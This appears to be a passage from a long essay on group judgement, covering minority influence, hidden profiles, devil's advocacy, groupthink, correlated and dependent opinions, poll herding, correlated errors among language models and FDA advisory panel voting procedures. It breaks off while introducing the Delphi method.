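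Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, argue that there is only one process, and that majorities have more influence mainly because they have more people. In their formula,

influence = s × N^t

where N is the number of people who hold a view, s is the effect of one person and t is less than one, so each additional person adds less than the one before. They describe an experiment in which 1,008 students at Ohio State University signed their names under "yes" or "no" on questions about local newspapers. A single earlier signature led 20% of those who would otherwise have disagreed to sign on the same side. Influence grew roughly as the cube root of the number of signatures.

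The blue-slide results do not fit this formula very well. If influence grows with the square root of the number of helpers, the faster rate that Latane and Wolf found in a version of Asch's experiment, four helpers should have 1.4 times as much influence as two. The theory also predicts that a source has more influence when fewer people share the pressure, which could raise the ratio to about two. The actual ratio was four, so being outnumbered seems to weaken people's influence by more than the difference in numbers would explain.

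In *Minority Influence*, Prislin (2022) concludes from six decades of research that minorities can change minds only under very restricted conditions, usually by forcing the majority to question its position. Prislin also notes that in groups that had to reach a joint decision, minorities often changed what people openly said about the issue itself. Moscovici's hidden conversions may therefore be more typical of people who read a minority's views on their own than of people in a meeting.

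### When each member holds a different part of the evidence

The disputes over slides concern facts that everyone can see. Dissent could be more useful when each person knows something that the others don't, as in the *hidden profiles* that the heart-rate experiment used. Suppose a committee of three is choosing between two candidates, Khan and Reid, and all merits count equally:

| | Khan | Reid |
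|---|---|---|
| Merits that all three members know | 3 | 1 |
| Further merits that only one member knows | 0 | 3, one per member |
| Merits that each member can see | 3 | 2 |
| Merits in total | 3 | 4 |

Every member of the committee prefers Khan, although Reid is better. A secret ballot would be unanimous and wrong, even though no member had influenced another. The committee can choose correctly only if its members talk, and they have little reason to talk because they already agree.

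Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of task in 1985 with groups of four. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the facts formed a hidden profile, only 18% did. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of such tasks, with 3,189 groups, and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the facts. Groups made better decisions when members mentioned more of their separately held facts. Whether they met in person or by computer made no difference.

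Groups tend to overlook facts that only one member knows, partly because those facts have fewer chances to come up. If each of three members mentions 40% of what she knows, a fact known to all three has a 78% chance of being mentioned, while a fact known to only one has a 40% chance. Groups also tend to compare preferences before they compare facts. In one group studied by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, three people who agreed at the start decided without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

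Even sharing all the information may not be enough for a group to reach a good judgement. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2003 that people who had formed a preference from partial information often kept it after reading everything, because they gave more weight to facts that supported it.

### Disagreement before the discussion

Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if their members disagreed at the start, and gave some groups information that should have split them between two wrong candidates. These groups chose the best candidate 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose information all pointed to the same wrong candidate.

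In a later experiment with more encouraging results, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001) had groups of three choose among three candidates for a professorship (*The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*). When each member started with a different favourite, half of the groups chose correctly. When two agreed and one dissented, 5% did, and when all three agreed on a wrong candidate, none did. But if three people favour three different candidates, one of them must favour the right one, so the groups may have succeeded because of that member and not because they disagreed.

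Schulz-Hardt and colleagues therefore used four candidates, so that three people could all disagree and all be wrong. The students were choosing a pilot for an airline. This table shows each candidate's good and bad points:

| | What each member knew | All the facts together |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates A, B and D | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |
| Candidate C | 3 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |

The students studied their own facts for 25 minutes, chose a favourite and handed in their notes. The experimenters then put them into groups according to their choices. Everyone knew that members had different information and that one candidate was clearly the best. The groups performed as follows:

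| Group at the start of the discussion | Number of groups | Chose C |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and nobody favoured C | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member favoured C | 42 | 62% |

Groups benefited most from having a member who favoured the right candidate. But groups whose members disagreed did better than groups that agreed, even when every member favoured a wrong candidate. It did not matter whether one person dissented from two others or all three disagreed with one another.

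The videotapes suggest how disagreement helped. Groups whose members disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups whose members agreed on a wrong candidate. When one member defends A and another defends B, each has to bring up the weaknesses of the other's candidate. Once both candidates look worse, the group is more likely to consider C, and the groups that discussed C most were the most likely to choose it.

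The benefit of disagreement among people who are all wrong is less certain than the other findings. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment, only 12 of the 46 groups that disagreed without a supporter of C chose the right pilot, against 2 of the 28 groups whose members all preferred the same wrong one. That difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and Stasser and Titus had found no benefit. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the earlier experiment failed because it relied on the information given to members to produce disagreement, which often didn't happen.

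### Asking someone to disagree

If everyone already agrees, a chair could appoint a *devil's advocate*, someone assigned to argue against the group whatever that person believes. Nemeth doubts that this can replace *authentic dissent*, which comes from someone who believes the minority view. She and her colleagues compared the two in experiments published in 2001.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Each participant exchanged arguments about a compensation case with three other people, whose messages the experimenters had written in advance. The participant favoured a small payment and learned that two of the others did too. In some groups, the third person argued for a large payment. Participants learned either that this was her real opinion or that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were the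 same in both cases.

Afterwards participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original view, whereas those who had faced authentic dissent considered both sides. In a second experiment, people produced more and better solutions after authentic dissent than after a devil's advocate, even when they knew that the advocate believed what she had been asked to argue. Doubts about her sincerity therefore can't be the whole explanation. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview for Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth says that people can't properly argue with someone who is playing a role. People may also feel that they have met their obligation to consider the other side once someone has officially argued for it.

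Research on management decisions is more favourable to devil's advocacy. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions on a hidden profile than groups that discussed it freely, but also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may be smaller when the shared facts favour the wrong option more strongly. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews which found that devil's advocacy and similar techniques improve group decisions, but they note that the improvement may come from the structure these techniques add to a discussion.

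In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy with *dialectical inquiry*, in which a group debates two opposing plans. Of the 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate took longer to produce their plans but based them on better assumptions.

The two literatures conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Nemeth compared an appointed critic with a sincere one, while the management researchers mostly compared an appointed critic with none. A group that contains a sincere dissenter should probably listen to her rather than appoint someone else as critic. A group without one may still gain from appointing a critic, though less than from including someone who disagrees. Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not how often a group with a devil's advocate makes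 the wrong decision.

A program could take the role of dissenter, so that no member has to risk offending a superior. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model argued against the prevailing view in 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior. The groups made some decisions with the program and some without. People, especially the junior members, were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome when the program took part. The study examined whether people felt safe and satisfied and whether they voiced their opinions, but not whether they judged better. Nemeth's results give some reason to doubt that they did, since members would know that the program was not a colleague arguing from conviction.

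### What dissent costs

Groups often punish the dissenters who help them. In an experiment that Stanley Schachter published in 1951, clubs of students discussed what should happen to a young offender called Johnny Rocco. One of Schachter's helpers agreed with the group throughout, another started out disagreeing and gave way, and a third held out to the end. Members talked most to the one who held out, mainly to change his mind. Afterwards they liked him least and tended to give him the dullest committee work. The helper who gave way did not suffer for having disagreed at first, so the group was punishing persistence, which is also what gave Moscovici's minorities their influence.

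Dissent makes discussions longer. In a study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups that disagreed talked for about 70% longer than those that agreed on a wrong candidate. The extra time is worthwhile when a group is choosing a pilot, but not when it is choosing where to have lunch.

A persistent minority can also be wrong, as Moscovici's helpers were about every slide. Consistency persuades people because it looks like confidence, but people can be consistent about false claims too. Suppose five people each have an independent judgement that is right 60% of the time, and they split four to one. The odds that the four are right are (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4 to 1. The dissenter is therefore right only 23% of the time, and a group that always gave in to her would do much worse than one that always outvoted her.

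But if three of the four had copied the fourth, the vote would be one judgement against another, and the dissenter would be as likely to be right as the majority. How seriously to take a lone dissenter therefore depends on how independently the others reached their view, which nobody can tell from the vote alone.

A minority can also drive people further from its view. Butera and colleagues mention a small set of studies in which this happened to minorities that seemed rigid and dogmatic. People also need to believe the minority might be right. When Mugny told participants in a version of Asch's experiment that the lines might be an optical illusion, the minority lost even its private influence, presumably because participants decided it had fallen for the illusion.

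### Groupthink

The best-known theory of what happens without dissent is *groupthink*. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced it in 1972 to explain why President Kennedy's able advisers approved the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, in which a small force of Cuban exiles landed in Cuba and was quickly defeated. Janis argued that members of a close-knit group may want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives properly. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for consent, put pressure on anyone who objects and come to think that the group cannot fail. This is most likely when the group is under stress, is cut off from outside advice and has a leader who makes his own preference clear.

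Janis drew these ideas from case studies of American foreign policy. He contrasted failures such as the Bay of Pigs and the escalation of the Vietnam War with successes such as the Cuban missile crisis, which Kennedy handled with many of the same advisers as the Bay of Pigs. However, Janis knew how each case had ended before he looked for the symptoms. People tend to judge a decision by its result, a habit that Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* calls outcome bias, so a confident, united cabinet looks reckless or resolute depending on how its decision turned out.

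Later researchers who used better records were less sure of Janis's account. Roderick Kramer (1998) re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using newly available documents and concluded that Kennedy and Johnson had thought more about their political position than about harmony among their advisers. In the same year, Randall Peterson and colleagues compared the top management teams of seven large companies at a time of success and a time of failure. The teams' behaviour was related to their performance, but some successful teams showed signs of groupthink and some failing teams showed signs of careful deliberation. Raters worked from accounts of the past, so their own beliefs about what makes a good team may have affected their ratings. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues make this objection to groupthink research in general.

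Experiments support parts of the theory. In 1977 Matie Flowers had teams work on a school's problems under leaders who either stated their own solution first or encouraged everyone to contribute. Teams whose leader gave a solution first suggested fewer solutions and used fewer of the facts they had. The team's closeness made no reliable difference, although it is the condition Janis emphasised most. In 1994 Brian Mullen and colleagues combined such experiments and found that closeness tended to harm decisions when it came from members liking one another and to improve them when it came from commitment to the task.

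Janis's defenders can fairly reply that an hour in a laboratory cannot reproduce the loyalty and stress of a cabinet in a crisis. But that reply makes his theory hard to refute, because supporters can use it to explain away any experiment that fails to support the theory. The theory also combines several things that can happen separately, such as self-censorship, a domineering leader and overconfidence. Asch's students and Flowers's teams provide good evidence for some of these, but there is only weak evidence that they form a single syndrome with closeness as its main cause.

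Groups can also make the mistakes that Janis described without any of the causes he proposed. The students in the study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had no domineering leader, no crisis and no friendships to protect, and they knew that each of them held facts the others lacked. Groups that began by agreeing on the wrong pilot still chose the wrong one 93% of the time.

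## What agreement is worth when opinions share a source

The groups that agreed on the wrong pilot did so because their members had read the same misleading facts. A *common source*, such as a shared teacher, dataset, method or adviser, can make people's errors alike even if nobody copies anyone or feels pressure to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several kinds: jurors may hear the same witness, scientists may share a method or a hypothesis, and a hot, noisy room can make everyone in it judge worse at the same time.

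Shared funding can also make findings less independent. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored research on the more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, a doctor who reads ten favourable company studies shouldn't treat them as ten independent opinions.

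### When a small group beats a large one

Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, modelled groups of animals that choose between two options, such as two feeding places, by majority. Each animal can use either of two cues. One cue, such as a landmark, looks the same to the whole group, so it is either right or wrong for everyone. Each animal observes the other cue separately, with independent errors.

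Suppose that both cues are right 60% of the time and that each animal follows its private observation two times in three. Every animal is then right 60% of the time, whatever the size of its group. The majority does better than that in a small group, but not in a very large one:

| Animals in the group | Majority right, if a third of choices follow the shared cue | Majority right, if all choices follow private observations |
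|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 65% | 68% |
| 13 | 67% | 77% |
| 101 | 61% | 98% |
| 1,001 | 60% | almost 100% |

Small groups have an advantage here because luck affects them more. When the shared cue is wrong, each animal has only a 40% chance of choosing correctly. A group of 13 still gets a correct majority 23% of the time, because by chance more animals than usual use their private observations, or those observations are unusually good. In a group of 101 this luck averages out, and the majority is right only 2% of the time. The larger group does better when the shared cue is right, but only by about three percentage points, because a group of 13 already does very well then.

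Adding members always helps if those who judge correctly from private observations form a majority on their own. When private observations are right 60% of the time, this requires fewer than one animal in six to follow the shared cue. The same limit applied to voters who copied an opinion leader, although these animals don't copy one another.

Kao and Couzin also calculated how often this condition holds across all possible reliabilities of the two cues. It holds in half of the cases if animals always use the more reliable cue, in 18% if they use each cue in proportion to its reliability, and never if they choose between the cues at random. These percentages don't measure how often large groups go wrong in practice, because they are based on every combination of reliabilities being equally common, and there is no reason to expect that in nature. The model also assumes that animals can't tell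 which cue they share, but people sometimes can. Committee members who know that they have all read the same report could give it less weight, which would help them far more than reducing the committee to 13.

In PsyPost's *Smaller groups exhibit more accurate decision-making* (2014), Couzin explains that the number of individuals making the decision is what matters, so a large group can stay large if it leaves the decision to a few members. Dividing a large group into subgroups may have a similar effect. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* describes how this can make the group decide as a smaller one would, which can be an advantage when its members share a cue.

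### Why more jurors can still help

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) seem to contradict this in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*. They prove that, under assumptions they consider defensible, large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

Condorcet's theorem assumes that jurors err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. The earlier example of jurors and a misleading witness shows how these assumptions can conflict. Over all trials, the jurors are right more often than not, but their errors are correlated. In the trials with a misleading witness, their errors are independent, but the jurors are usually wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, because each assumption is plausible only when we describe the trials in a way that makes the other implausible.

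The revised theorem requires jurors' errors to be independent only once we hold fixed the evidence and everything else the jurors share. It also allows jurors to be worse than a coin toss in some cases, provided that, for any given margin, their chance of being right is above 50% by that margin at least as often as it is below 50% by the same margin. The jurors in the example meet this condition, since they are 20 points above in three quarters of trials and 20 points below in one quarter. A larger jury is then more accurate than a smaller one, but its accuracy still levels off at 75%.

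The animals in the feeding example don't satisfy this condition. Their chance of being right is 23 points above 50% when the shared cue is right and 10 points below when it is wrong, but never 10 points above. A wrong cue misleads them so mildly that a small group can often still decide correctly. So whether a committee should add members depends partly on how badly its shared evidence misleads people when that evidence is wrong, which the committee will rarely know.

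With a ceiling of 75%, better evidence helps more than additional jurors. Dietrich and Spiekermann say that their theorem restores the importance of education and deliberation, which seem unnecessary if any large enough crowd of slightly competent people is practically certain to be right. The ceiling might disappear if every new member brought new evidence, as when each doctor runs a separate test on the same patient. But something unusual about the patient could make all the tests misleading.

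### Ten people who say the same thing

People who need advice often hear only the opinions and have to judge how much the agreement is worth. If ten people say a claim is true, and each is right 70% of the time, one report multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Ten independent reports multiply the odds by (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800. But if nine of the ten are repeating the first, all ten together multiply the odds by only about 2.3.

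Goldman gives a rule that covers both cases and those in between. Once we have heard the first person, each further person who agrees multiplies the odds by

chance that she agrees if the claim is true / chance that she agrees if the claim is false

A guru's blind followers agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is one and their agreement adds no evidence, even though they are exactly as reliable as he is. Someone who agrees with him only 80% of the time also adds none if she is just as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

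Most real followers fall somewhere between repeating a report automatically and judging independently. Suppose the other nine people hear the first report, think about it, and each accept it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.5 if it is false. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that the report is true by 1.8. If the nine decide independently of one another, given the truth, all ten reports together multiply the odds by 2.3 × 1.8⁹, or about 460.

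The nine people are very useful together, even though each accepts half the false claims they hear, because all nine would accept a false claim only 0.2% of the time and a true one 39% of the time. If one of them refused, that response would multiply the odds by 0.1/0.5, or one fifth, and the total odds would fall from about 460 to about 50.

The result depends heavily on the nine deciding independently. If they all look the claim up in the same reference book, they have made one check between them:

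| How the other nine came to agree | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Each judged the claim alone | 4,800 | 99.98% |
| Each checked the first report separately | 460 | 99.8% |
| All checked it in the same book | 4.2 | 81% |
| All repeated it | 2.3 | 70% |

In all four cases an outsider hears the same ten reports.

### The dispute over counting heads

Goldman concludes that a non-expert can't simply side with the larger number of experts, because a smaller group may deserve more trust if its members are more reliable and more independent. Even experts who have never influenced each other have often learned from the same third person. Goldman accepts that a large majority can be good evidence when its members check one another's work, as scientists normally do, but thinks that closer splits often give a non-expert little basis for choosing a side.

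Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. He offers a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. One reason is that followers choose whom to follow. If specialists are better than the public at recognising which of their colleagues are competent, the fact that many of them defer to the same colleague is some evidence that she is right.

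The philosopher Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and rejected the principle that dependent opinions add nothing. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain that Lackey first sets aside cases of partial dependence. If two experts read the same new book and each judges it with her own expertise, their agreement is worth more than either opinion alone. Cases in which one person's opinion rests entirely on another's are harder.

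Barnett discusses such a case in *Belief Dependence*. During a logic exam, a student who is stuck looks at the answers of three equally able friends. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another, but Chad copied his from Beth. Lackey would say that Chad's agreement adds something if he checked Beth's answer, or at least considered whether she was reliable. If he copied blindly, Lackey would say it adds nothing, because he was not thinking rationally and so was not really Beth's equal. On this view, we don't need a principle about dependence to explain why blind copying adds nothing.

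Barnett replies with an example in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by how they strut, and one woman, Dawn, judges it by how they move their heads. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an outsider should consider the two equally likely, because the millions all use the same method and so count as one opinion. This seems right, and it's hard to see how Lackey's explanation could account for it.

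Barnett's own test is whether the outsider could have predicted the agreement. If she could be certain that Chad would agree with Beth, she learns nothing from his agreement. If Chad catches and corrects half of Beth's mistakes, she couldn't be certain, so his agreement counts as evidence. By Goldman's rule, it doubles the odds that Beth is right, provided Chad never changes her correct answers.

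This test also deals with Lackey's case in which Chad looks into Beth's reliability before copying her. His copying shows an outsider that he thought well of Beth, but it adds nothing if the outsider already knows that. His good opinion of her would have been worth just as much if he had missed the exam.

Barnett recognises that predictability doesn't fully determine what agreement is worth. Suppose Chad rolls a die and copies Beth unless he gets a six, in which case he gives the opposite answer. Nobody can be sure he will agree with her, yet his agreement is worthless because the die has nothing to do with logic. Goldman's ratio gives this result directly, since Chad agrees five times in six whether Beth is right or wrong. It also gives the right answer for the chickens and for the various kinds of copying, which makes it the more useful rule in practice.

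Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call "dependent". Lackey and Barnett agree that blind copying adds no evidence and that careful checking adds some. It is harder to decide how much to trust a majority when nobody knows how its members reached their view, and a formula can't settle that.

David Estlund argued in 1994 that voters can defer to opinion leaders without losing their independence in Condorcet's sense. Condorcet's theorem allows a voter to listen to a leader, as long as she is as likely to be right when he is wrong as when he is right. If she hears his arguments, accepts 70% of his true claims and rejects 70% of his false ones, she is just as useful as a voter who never heard him. Estlund also showed that influence can make voters more competent without making their errors correlated. But this only works if voters are good at spotting the leader's mistakes, unlike those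 in the earlier example, who copied him.

### Polls that agree too well

Outsiders who can't find out how people reached their opinions can sometimes learn something from how much the opinions differ. For example, chance alone should make election polls differ by a known amount. If two candidates are tied and a pollster asks 800 people picked at random, the lead in the poll has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so only about 52% of such polls should show a lead of 2.5 points or less. If far more of them do, pollsters may be adjusting their numbers to match other polls or not publishing unusual results.

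Just before the 2024 US presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver applied this reasoning to 249 October polls from the seven closest states. In 193 of them, or 78%, the candidates were within 2.5 points of each other. Silver calculated that only about 55% should have been that close, even if all seven states were exactly tied, and put the odds against so many close polls at 9.5 trillion to one.

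That calculation treats each poll as a simple random sample, which modern polls are not. The political scientists Josh Clinton and John Lapinski pointed out the same week that pollsters' weighting could also make their results more alike. Many pollsters ask people how they voted last time, then weight the answers so that the sample matches the last election's result. This removes much of the chance variation, because a sample that happens to include too many Republicans no longer shows a large Republican lead.

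A rough calculation shows how much weighting by past vote could narrow the spread of polls. Suppose 85% of the people in a poll voted last time, 95% of those are sticking with the same party, and everyone else splits evenly. With perfect weighting, the standard deviation of the lead falls from 3.5 points to about 2, and about 80% of polls of a tied race show a lead of 2.5 points or less. This is close to what Silver found, and it doesn't require any pollster to look at anyone else's results. Real weighting is imperfect, and not every pollster weights by past vote, so some herding may well have happened too. But the odds of 9.5 trillion to one assume simple random sampling, so they count against that assumption rather than against the pollsters' honesty.

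Pollsters sometimes hold back unusual results. The day before the 2015 British general election, when most polls showed the two main parties almost level, the firm Survation found a six-point Conservative lead. It didn't publish the poll, and its chief executive later said the figures had seemed too far out of line with everyone else's. The Conservatives won by between six and seven points. The firm was protecting its reputation, like the manager who copies a decision she doubts.

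A pollster who herds by hiding an unusual result throws away information, whereas one who weights by past vote adds some, which may make each poll more accurate. But if all pollsters weight to the same past election, they all assume that the electorate has not changed in ways the weights miss. In 2024 Donald Trump won all seven swing states, by about one to five and a half points, so polls that showed ties mostly erred in the same direction.

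Looking separately at pollsters who don't weight by past vote could help tell the two explanations apart. If their results also vary too little, weighting by past vote can't be the reason. But a normal spread would not prove that polls are fully independent. If every pollster misses the same kind of voter, their results can differ by as much as chance predicts and still all be wrong in the same direction.

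### Asking several language models

Different language models may make the same mistakes without ever seeing one another's answers, because developers train them on much of the same text by similar methods. Someone who asks three models the same question may therefore have fewer independent opinions than she thinks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so that shared correct answers would not make them look alike. On one set of questions, this happened 60% of the time. Errors were more alike when two models had the same developer or underlying architecture, and when both were more accurate. The link with accuracy may come partly from the questions, since some wrong answers are nearly right and more accurate models may be more likely to choose those when they err.

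*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found a stronger pattern. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes this shortfall to correlated errors, but unequal ability probably contributed, since weaker models can outvote a stronger one even when their errors are independent. The paper also concludes that the models collectively know the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

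*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the figure almost the same. By the formula for correlated judges, three forecasters like this are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more like them would never bring the total above 1.3. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which would make three people worth between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters.

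Some of that 0.77 probably reflects bad luck that no forecaster could have avoided. If two good forecasters each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both make the same large error, even if they reasoned differently. The figures for people also come from earlier research, not the same 568 questions, so the gap between models and people could be smaller than it looks.

Similar advisers can make each person who consults them more accurate and still make the crowd's average less accurate. If 100 people's estimates are each typically off by 10, and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 1. Suppose each person then asks the same model, which is also typically off by 10, and moves halfway to its answer. Each person's typical error falls to about 7, so everyone has good reason to ask. But every estimate now contains half of the model's error, so the average is typically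 off by about 5.

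## Procedures that keep judgements independent, and what they cost

A group can rarely undo the influence of an adviser all its members have consulted, but it can control when they learn one another's views. In August 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, changed this timing for its advisory panels. Each panel consists of about a dozen outside experts who spend a day questioning the company and FDA staff about a product, discuss it among themselves and then vote on questions such as whether it is safe.

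Members of FDA advisory committees used to vote aloud in turn, each explaining their vote before the next person spoke. They now vote all at once, at first by raising their hands and later by pressing a button, and explain their votes only after the count. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) mentions the risk of "momentum", in which early votes sway later ones, and the agency cited Banerjee's model of herding in support. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees*, point out that voting at once also helps members answer the same question. When members explained their votes in turn, an explanation could change how later members understood the question, so they might answer a different one.

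### What happened on the drug panels

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, compares 563 panel meetings from before and after the change. The share of votes that were unanimous fell from about 45% to 26%. After adjusting for differences in the products, questions and panel members, the researchers estimated a smaller fall, from 44.5% to 32.1%.

Fewer unanimous votes do not necessarily mean better advice, so the researchers looked at what later happened to 215 drugs that the panels had recommended and the FDA had approved. A *boxed warning* is the most serious warning on an American drug label, and a drug can receive one at approval or later.

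| What happened after approval | Panel voted in turn | Panel voted at once |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued because of safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Received its first boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Already had a boxed warning and received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

Panels recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so the improvement did not come from rejecting more drugs. But the older drugs had been on sale for longer, which gave problems more time to appear. When the researchers allowed for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically reliable. The estimate for stronger warnings showed an increase, though it was very imprecise.

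The fall in first warnings may have another explanation. Of the drugs approved before the change, 39% had a boxed warning from the start, compared with 53% of those approved afterwards. If the riskiest drugs were more likely to receive a warning on approval, fewer of them were left to receive a first one later. Better panels may have spotted the risks sooner, but the FDA may also have become more cautious after 2004, when critics blamed it for failing to act on the dangers of the painkiller Vioxx. Nobody can check whether the panels also rejected fewer good drugs, because drugs they reject rarely reach the market.

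### Copied votes or poorer discussion

The obvious explanation for the extra unanimity is that later voters copied earlier ones. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated how often this happened. In their model, every panel member has a private assessment of the drug, and some vote on that assessment alone while others also consider earlier votes. Simultaneous votes show how often members agree when they cannot copy each other. Using this model, Newham and Midjord attribute much of the additional agreement in sequential votes to herding.

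Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, presumably because earlier votes usually agreed with a member's own view or were too evenly split to change it. On a panel of 13, that is about one vote per question, which is enough to matter for unanimity because a single dissenter can prevent it. Temporary members, whom the FDA invites for particular meetings, were more prone to herding than regular members.

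Members who voted in turn also heard one another's reasons, so a herd vote in this sense is not necessarily blind copying. One former panel member told Newham and Midjord that he had perhaps a 10% chance of changing his vote after hearing his colleagues, and that he was as likely to move against the trend as with it.

The Management Science study offers a different explanation, in which the voting rule changes the discussion before the vote. A member who expects to hear other people's votes and reasons before she votes can wait quietly. If everyone votes at once, she has to find out before the vote what her colleagues know. The transcripts fit this explanation. After the change, the share of questions that members addressed to a colleague by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and members' speaking time became more equal.

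The researchers measured how broad each discussion was by using software that represents words as points in space, with similar words close together, and calculating how widely the words spread. The spread along each dimension grew by about 3% on average. In the statistical analysis, this broader discussion accounted for 52.5% of the fall in unanimity, and the remaining fall was not distinguishable from zero.

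That result doesn't rule out copying. The estimate of the remaining effect was so imprecise that the effect could have been zero or as large as the whole original effect. Also, nobody assigned panels to have broad discussions. A complicated drug may give experts more to discuss and more to disagree about, even if the discussion doesn't cause the disagreement. Copying and poorer discussion could also both play a part, and Newham and Midjord's method would probably count some of the effect of poorer discussion as herding, because poorer discussion also makes votes more alike.

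Which explanation is right matters most to committees that hardly discuss anything before they vote. Simultaneous voting will help them immediately if the problem is copying, but if the problem is poor discussion, it will help only if members respond by asking one another more questions. There is some evidence that discussion on these panels is valuable. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, modelled meetings from 2007 to 2020 and estimated that reducing the time for questions would generally make recommendations much less accurate. They estimated accuracy from the model rather than measuring it from how the drugs turned out.

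All panels changed their voting method on the same day, so neither study of the change could compare them with panels that kept voting in turn. Other changes around 2007 could therefore be partly responsible for the results. That year, for example, Congress limited the number of panel members with financial ties to drug companies. Both studies adjusted for such ties, and the Management Science results held when the comparison covered only the three years before and after the change. The shorter comparison makes slow trends a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out another sudden change at about the same time.

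### Who speaks first

Having everyone vote at the same time does not stop early speakers from influencing the discussion. In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, David Broniatowski and Christopher Magee studied a panel on heart and circulation devices, using meetings from 1997 to 2005 in which at least one member disagreed with the majority. Members seated where they spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at the same time.

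A simple cascade would not produce this pattern, since it should make later voters more likely to join the majority. Early speakers may win others over, so that the majority forms around their views, while those who speak last have had less chance to persuade anyone. However, the study leaves out unanimous votes, where herding would have been most complete. It also covers only one panel, and the evidence for votes cast at once is fairly weak (p = 0.045). Still, a chair can easily vary who speaks first, and loses little if the effect is not real.

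### Writing an answer down first

The simplest protection is for everyone to write down an answer before the discussion starts. This greatly reduced conformity among the students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, and it prevents early mistakes from spreading as they did in Frey and van de Rijt's sequential votes. It also leaves a record of what people thought before anyone influenced them.

In 2010 Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned the others' preferences at the start of a hidden-profile task paid less attention to the facts that followed and made worse decisions. A committee choosing between job candidates could therefore collect its members' preferences, discuss what each member knows about the candidates, and reveal the preferences only afterwards.

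Writing an answer down can also make people defend it, which is useful when the group is wrong but harmful when they are wrong themselves. A chair can reduce the problem by telling members that they will answer again after the discussion and that nobody will hold them to their first answer.

### The Delphi method

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. It lets experts learn from one another without meeting:

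1. Each expert answers a question alone and gives reasons.
2. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
3. Each expert reconsiders and answers again in private.
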